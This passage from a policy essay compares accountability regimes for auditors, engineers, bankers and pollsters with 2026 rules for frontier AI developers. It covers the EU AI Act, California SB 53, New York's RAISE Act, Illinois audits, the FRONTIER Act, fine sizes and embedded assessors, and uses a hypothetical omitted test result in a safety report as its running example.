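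Some of the rules are getting looser too. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends auditors, reports in its *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) a proposal to drop the requirement that the largest firms include someone from outside the firm in overseeing their quality control. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

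The board is still active. It reportedly set up five specialist enforcement units in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*) and, the same month, carried out the largest mass revocation in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). Under a recent PCAOB rule, a firm that files no annual report and pays no fee for two years can lose its registration from autumn 2026. The 97 were most likely dormant firms of this kind, so the revocation was probably less tough than it sounds.

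### Permits for engineering firms in British Columbia

In August 2014 a dam holding waste from the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia failed and sent millions of cubic metres of water and sludge into nearby lakes. The province's engineering regulator, now called Engineers and Geoscientists British Columbia, eventually disciplined three individuals. One had become the dam's engineer of record without enough experience. Somebody else at the firm must have thought the appointment acceptable, but the regulator had authority only over engineers, not over the companies that employed them.

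Since 2021, the province's Professional Governance Act has also required organisations that practise engineering there, including companies, sole practitioners and public bodies, to hold a permit. Each organisation must name two kinds of people. A "responsible registrant" is a licensed engineer who answers for how the organisation manages its engineering work. A "responsible officer" is a senior leader, not necessarily an engineer, with the authority to make the organisation follow its own procedures. The second role matters more for a company in which executives overrule specialists, because it prevents the executives from leaving all the responsibility with the engineer.

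The organisation must also write a plan covering ethics, quality management and continuing education. The regulator audits the organisation against this plan about once every five years, and can fine it or suspend or cancel its permit. Individual engineers are still accountable for their own work.

The scheme has barely completed one cycle of audits, so nobody can yet tell whether it prevents failures. The audits also check only whether a firm has procedures and follows them, not whether a dam will hold. In the case of the omitted test result, a plan would help if it required someone to compare every published report with the full list of tests, but not if it only promised "high standards of reporting".

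### Named executives in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility because so many people shared in each decision that nobody seemed to have made it. Regulators could fine a bank, but its shareholders bore the cost. Parliament responded by creating the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later extended to insurers and most other financial firms.

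Each firm gives its most senior people written statements of what they are responsible for, and banks also draw up a map showing that no important area lacks an owner. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. It can later fine or ban a manager if three things are true:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for that part of the firm's activities at the time;
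- the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

The regulator has to prove all three. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before the regime took effect.

The case most relevant to software concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and up to 1.9 million customers could not get into their accounts properly, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, one regulator also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca, who had not written the faulty software, had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure the bank checked them properly.

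The same reasoning would apply to the executive in charge of safety reports at an AI company, even if a test result was omitted only because of an old template. The regulator would ask whether the executive had set up a reasonable check, and would not have to establish who deleted what. In this case, the executive probably had not set up such a check.

Regulators have rarely used this power. In the best-known case, in 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Staley kept his job. Supporters reply that the regime works mainly by making managers careful. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said it had improved behaviour, but this is weak evidence, since firms have little reason to tell their regulator otherwise. Firms also complain about paperwork, and in July 2025 the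 government proposed to halve the burden.

### Pollsters who never joined

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has no legal powers, but it will judge companies and people who have never joined. Its best-known case began when it asked 21 organisations how they had conducted their polls before the 2008 presidential primaries. Only Strategic Vision LLC, an Atlanta company, refused to give enough information. Someone then filed a complaint, and in September 2009 AAPOR announced that the firm had violated AAPOR's code by withholding basic facts about polls in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, including response rates and how it had weighted the answers (AAPOR, 2009).

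AAPOR did not use the word "censure" in its announcement, though accounts of the case often do. It stressed that it had examined only disclosure, not the polls' accuracy. The firm's chief executive, David Johnson, said that he had supplied everything in June 2009 and would take legal action. He compared the ruling to a private club enforcing its dress code on a public golf course, according to Research Live's *Strategic Vision chief vows legal action over AAPOR rap*. AAPOR said he had sent only part of the information, and only after hearing of its initial finding.

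The announcement did hurt the firm. The Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs, a think tank, took down a Strategic Vision survey after the firm would not answer its questions, and hired a different pollster for a new survey (OCPA's *Strategic Revision*). A blog post, *Don't trust Strategic Vision's reported poll numbers* (2009), quotes the New York Times as saying that news organisations were reconsidering their use of the firm's numbers. The firm published no statewide poll for six months, until March 2010, according to Research Live (2010).

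AAPOR deserves only part of the credit for this. Two days after the announcement, the statistician Nate Silver published an analysis suggesting that the firm might have invented its results. Johnson denied this accusation, which was far more damaging than AAPOR's finding. But Silver was looking at the firm because of that finding, and without it fewer people would have taken notice.

AAPOR had revised its procedures for such cases in May 2009, a few months before the announcement. Under AAPOR's *Schedule of Procedures for Code Violations*, anyone can complain about any person or firm. If the accused does not respond within 30 days, a committee of three to five members proceeds with the evidence it has. AAPOR can suspend or expel members, but its strongest sanction against non-members is public criticism. Esomar, an international research association, takes up cases against non-members only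 when it considers this necessary to protect its code or the reputation of research, and it starts by asking them to stop (Esomar's *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026)).

AAPOR could name Strategic Vision because the charge was narrow. Whether a firm has released its response rates is a plain matter of fact, so a finding that it hasn't is fairly easy to defend in court. The ACM's lawyers worried about defamation in cases of harassment, where the facts are much harder to prove. A finding that a company left a test out of its report would be more like AAPOR's finding against Strategic Vision.

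AAPOR's members amended the code in June 2026, mostly to deal with AI. Researchers must now disclose how they used AI, and may not describe AI-generated answers as a "poll". AAPOR's *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026) lists no change to enforcement and no new duties for organisations as such. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), whether or not they are members, but its pledges are still made by individuals. AAPOR "does not certify the professional competence of any person or organizations", so it has no certificate to withdraw from a firm. It can act against companies only because its 2009 procedures allow complaints about them.

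One of the code's rules would fit the omitted test result well. Researchers must correct distortions of their data or analysis, including those "made by our research partners, co-investigators, sponsors, or clients", and must do so publicly if the distortion was public. A statistician bound by this rule would have to correct the omission even if someone else had cut the table. But they would also have to keep the client's proprietary information confidential, and the code does not specify which duty takes precedence.

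### What the models depended on

| Model | Who registers | What the regulator checks | Whom it can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Firms that audit companies listed in the United States | Selected audits and quality control | Firms and the people in them |
| British Columbia permits | Organisations that practise engineering | Whether the organisation follows its own plan | Organisations and licensed engineers |
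| Senior Managers Regime | Financial firms, whose senior managers also need approval | Who is responsible for what, and whether they took reasonable steps | Firms and named managers |
| AAPOR | Nobody | Only what a complaint raises | Anyone, but outsiders only by public criticism |

The first three regulators control something that a firm needs by law. A listed company must publish audited accounts, and only a registered firm may audit them, so an audit firm cannot disregard its regulator as Johnson did.

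Access to records matters just as much. PCAOB inspectors can read an audit's working papers even if nobody has complained about the audit, and a firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its registration. AAPOR spent more than a year asking Strategic Vision for a few basic facts and never got some of them. The refusal was itself the offence, but AAPOR could not have found out whether the polls were real.

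Customers can partly make up for missing legal power if they care. Newspapers and think tanks dropped or questioned Strategic Vision because an unreliable poll embarrasses whoever publishes it. AAPOR later set up a Transparency Initiative, whose member organisations promise to disclose their methods, and the website FiveThirtyEight used to consider participation when rating pollsters. Customers help less when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a business that uses an AI model to answer emails loses nothing if the same model can help a stranger make a weapon.

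### Capture, box-ticking and too few firms

A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The PCAOB has had one clear scandal of this sort. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained leaked lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine and had improved the files in advance. To prevent capture, Sarbanes-Oxley allows only two of the five board members to be current or former certified public accountants. It offers less protection against the SEC, which appoints the members and approves the budget. There is no public evidence that the new chair influenced his old firm's report, but the secrecy of the process makes it hard for outsiders to rule out improper influence by anyone. The published results may be the best safeguard, because they allowed outsiders to notice how abruptly the results improved.

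Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, raised a different complaint in 2026, arguing that inspections focus on procedural documentation and not on whether audits catch serious problems. She pointed out that deficiency rates had risen over the past decade while fewer companies had to correct their published accounts. She wants to move the board's duties to the SEC. *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, by a PCAOB board member, likewise classifies 27% of the board's enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 as "traffic violations", such as failing to file a form.

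Those orders produced only 6% of the fines, so the board was at least reserving its large penalties for other violations. Corrections to accounts are also an imperfect test, since a company corrects only the errors that somebody finds. Working papers are the only evidence of what an auditor did. At Zhen Hui, the missing evidence concerned whether the client had earned its revenue, which is what investors most want to know. Senator Elizabeth Warren drew the opposite conclusion to Ho's and urged the PCAOB in May 2026 to strengthen its inspections and enforcement.

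Ho's case for the SEC has some support from another PCAOB board member, whose *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* explains that an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends the board's penalty against a firm or auditor until the SEC decides otherwise. The SEC can therefore act faster against someone dangerous. But if it took over the board's work, it would have to keep up the routine inspections, which it never carried out before 2002.

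The shortage of large firms is harder to fix, and it weakens enforcement because a firm that knows it is too important to close has less reason to fear its regulator. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value, and losing one of these firms could leave many of those companies without a suitable auditor. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of indicting the firm. Many observers attributed that decision to fear of repeating Andersen's collapse.

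Regulators can respond with penalties that don't close the firm. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in a fraud that EY's German firm had failed to detect, Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 in 2023 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years. The fine was trivial, but the ban sent new business to EY's competitors without putting its existing clients at risk. Even a ban like this works only if clients can hire another auditor. Firms are not allowed to audit companies they advise, so a large bank that buys consulting from two of the Big Four may find that only one other firm can replace its auditor.

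## What binds frontier AI developers today

Several governments now regulate frontier AI developers directly, though none inspects them as closely as the PCAOB inspects audit firms. A California law has applied since January 2026, European officials gained the power to fine the companies in August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. Apart from these laws, the main constraints are promises the companies can revise and outside assessors they invited in.

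### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. By default, this category includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. According to the European Commission, the rules cover anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer therefore cannot avoid them by moving its engineers abroad, as it might avoid an American licensing law.

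The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that offers companies one accepted way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show its compliance in some other way. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, including its evaluation results, but the public gets at most a summary.

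The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which is a small team to judge the work of companies with thousands of engineers.

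The AI Office has at least started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules yet.

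The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches and caps them at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is an offence in itself, according to the fuller wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

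Draft EU rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The ACM, by contrast, normally allows 180 days for a complaint.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and "the results of those assessments", according to the act's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

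SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

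Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include publishing a report that leaves out something the act requires, making a misleading statement, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, so New York can add detail without passing another statute. In the final version, legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

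Illinois went further than either in July 2026, when it became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
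| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The three state laws can miss models at the frontier because they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year fell below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish test results for those models. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January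 2027 whether to update the definition. A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to measure but less likely to miss a dangerous model.

### What Washington has done

Congress has passed no comparable law. President Trump has used executive orders, including one signed on 11 December 2025 that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order does not repeal a state law, so New York and Illinois could still complete theirs.

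In June 2026 the White House issued another order, this one on promoting advanced AI and security. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. It would require large developers to register with a new official in the Commerce Department, publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), so a misleading report left online for 100 days could cost a developer up to $100 million.

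In return, the bill would stop states from setting their own requirements on catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incidents. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there. If Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

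### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, about $7.7 million an hour, the company takes in SB 53's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes.

The maximum EU fine is harder to work out because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year, and Anthropic is growing very fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate, its turnover for the whole of 2025 would have been $5.6 billion, and a fine decided in December 2026 could reach 3% of that, or $168 million. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, annual turnover would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion.

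| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.006% | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.02% | 23 minutes |
| EU, at the 2025 rate | $168 million | 1% | 22 hours |
| EU, at the 2026 rate | $2.04 billion | 12% | 11 days |

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught. Suppose reporting the biological-weapons result would delay a model by a week and cost the company a tenth of that week's revenue, about $129 million. A fine of $168 million would make hiding the result unprofitable only if the company thought it had more than a 77% chance of paying. For a $2 billion fine, a chance of about 6% would be enough. The $1 million fine would be too small even if discovery were certain.

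This comparison leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, which could easily exceed the fine. It also counts delayed revenue as lost, though some customers would wait. But the gap is so wide that SB 53's fines have little deterrent effect, so compliance must depend on publicity and on companies' wish to obey the law. The EU's maximum fine would be large enough to matter to a frontier developer, although regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence.

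### Promises that companies can change

Before these laws, the public depended largely on developers' promises. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

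Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would not stop the others. Similarly, an engineer who refuses an order cannot stop the work if the employer can find someone else to do it. But Anthropic made its promise in 2023 despite already having competitors. Outsiders who relied on the promise learned that the company would keep it only as long as it thought doing so was worthwhile.

SB 53 gives such promises some legal force, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore promise to pause at a certain level of danger, then withdraw the promise before reaching that level. The attorney general could act only if the company broke the promise while it was still in force.

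The companies could instead agree to pause together, but that may be illegal. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of unlawfully agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim is unproven, but good intentions would be a weak defence. NSPE, the engineers' society, once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A joint pause would be much safer legally if Congress authorised it.

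### Open letters and declarations

Frontier AI developers also face public criticism from people who have no power to fine them. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and they also cited the dropped commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

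Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the statement reached investors when they were paying attention. But "safe" is a matter of judgement, so Anthropic can dispute the statement indefinitely. AAPOR's finding against Strategic Vision was harder to dismiss because it concerned specific facts that the pollster had not released.

Mathematicians have also tried to influence AI companies, but they too have no way to penalise the companies. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, who included Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that mathematicians want to understand a problem, and that solving it is only a proxy for understanding. Less than four weeks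 later, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for mathematical work to humans. AI companies follow their own customs. OpenAI signs papers in the company's name and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Journals could refuse such papers, but a company can publish a proof on its own website and still get worldwide attention.

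Mathematicians have some influence over AI companies because the companies want their expert opinion. In November 2026, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, but said the company had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. OpenAI could hardly welcome the first conclusion and ignore the second. This influence is shrinking because software can now check many proofs without a committee. Safety experts are in a stronger position, since no software can certify that a model is safe.

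### Assessors inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has had unusually close access to Anthropic since October 2026. Six of its staff can work there much as employees do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

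OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that they publish independently but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR has already used its access to contradict Anthropic. In a 5 November report, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing an unfavourable result to be published.

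Outsiders still have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be the real reason, but if a fact would interest competitors, the public should probably know it as well.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The filing came five days after METR's report, but this wording makes it hard to tell whether the report changed anyone's mind.

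Unlike a bank, which cannot turn away a government examiner, a developer can end an assessor's access by letting their agreement lapse. METR could embarrass the company by announcing that it had lost access, but it would still lose the information it needs for its work. Assessors therefore have a reason to be selective about which disagreements they pursue. The same organisation also appears on both companies' lists, which suggests that few qualified assessors are available.

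### Licensing the company

A law could allow AI developers to operate only if they cooperate with inspectors. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

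Licensing the company avoids several problems with licensing engineers. Congress would not have to define "AI engineer", and the sanction would fall on the organisation that decides what to release. If the licence covered sales, the company could not avoid it by moving staff abroad.

It doesn't settle how dangerous a model may be before the agency should refuse permission. A licence that depends on honest reporting would be easier to administer. The agency would check whether the company had disclosed every dangerous-capability test and given inspectors access to the records. It could refuse to license the next model until the company complied.

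Few governments would dare to close Anthropic or OpenAI, or one of the Big Four audit firms. Suspending one model is a more believable threat, because customers could go back to an older model while the developer fixed the new one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company that developed it, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, and wilful violations would be crimes.

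The bill also limits how officials could misuse this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These limits are worth having, because an administration could otherwise threaten to block a company's main product to win an unrelated dispute. But because the risk has to be imminent, the power would be of little use against a report that is merely deceptive.

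### Licensing the assessors

Another proposal is to regulate the people who check AI companies, without licensing the people who build the AI. In what supporters call frontier AI auditing, outsiders with access to confidential records would verify a company's safety claims and publish an opinion.

In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, an early proposal for private certification of AI systems. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to set the standards and certify the systems. The first draft would have helped developers of certified systems defend themselves in injury lawsuits. Participation would have been voluntary, so this legal protection was the main reason to take part. The bill does not appear to have become law.

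SB 813 let developers choose their certifier, which was its weakness. A certifier that failed too many models would lose customers to a more lenient one, whose certificate would protect the developer just as well in court. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a careless certifier, but would first have to find out that it was careless.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one. That organization could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a press release published by Capitol Releases.

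Assessors are better subjects for a licence than engineers because they decide their own opinions, while an engineer's employer decides what to publish. A regulator that punishes an assessor's dishonest opinion therefore punishes whoever controlled it. Assessors would also be few enough to supervise, and losing the licence would end an assessor's business.

The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is very hard to do. If an assessor estimated that a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, the expected loss would be ten lives, and the developer could plausibly claim that the model's medical uses would save more. Another assessor could put the chance at one in ten and reject the same model. Neither would have broken a professional rule, so the regulator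 could not easily discipline either.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the more manageable task of checking whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. They can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published reports. The developer may restrict note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which makes one person answerable for it, as an engineer's seal does.

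The Illinois law lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, who will usually want to be hired again the next year. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe fall on developers, so an auditor who signs a careless report has little to fear under the law. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants wrote the established standards for auditing company accounts. Someone will have to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a developer has reported its dangerous-capability tests properly.

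The obvious improvement is to combine the two approaches by having licensed auditors answer a narrow question. A public body could also assign auditors to developers, who would still pay for the audits. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether assessors were independent of the industry. Congress would learn of any lack of independence but would still have to fix it.

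### Which rule would catch the omitted test result

SB 53 fits the case best. The company's own policy set the threshold for the biological-weapons test, so the test was almost certainly part of its framework, and the act requires the company to publish a summary of the result. Omitting the result therefore makes the report incomplete and probably misleading. The executives could not plead good faith, because they knew the result they were hiding.

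The act applies even if an old template causes the omission by accident. The good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, and a report without a required result is incomplete whatever anyone intended. The attorney general would not have to determine which of four employees was to blame. The penalty depends on how serious the violation was, so an honest mistake should bring a much smaller penalty than a deception.

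If the attorney general counted the incomplete report and the misleading statement as separate violations, the company would face a maximum penalty of $2 million, or about 16 minutes of revenue at Anthropic's rate. If training the model had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would not have required the report.

The EU could impose a far larger fine, up to 3% of the company's turnover, but it might have no case. Under the code of practice, the company sends its full results to the AI Office. If it sent all three and removed one only from the public version, it may have met its obligations to the EU. If it also removed that result from the AI Office's version, it would have misled the regulator and risked the fine.

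Both laws depend on someone discovering a violation. California sends no inspectors, so the attorney general would probably need a report from the statistician, whom the act protects from retaliation. The AI Office can demand documents, but it has to suspect that something is missing before it knows which ones to request.

An Illinois auditor would have the best chance of noticing the omission without a tip, by comparing the company's list of tests with its published report. Audits are annual and the first are due in 2028, so the public could rely on a false report for many months before the auditor read it. METR's staff at Anthropic could find such an omission sooner, since they can already look at internal work. An assessor at OpenAI could find it only if the agreed scope of the assessment included the biological-weapons test.
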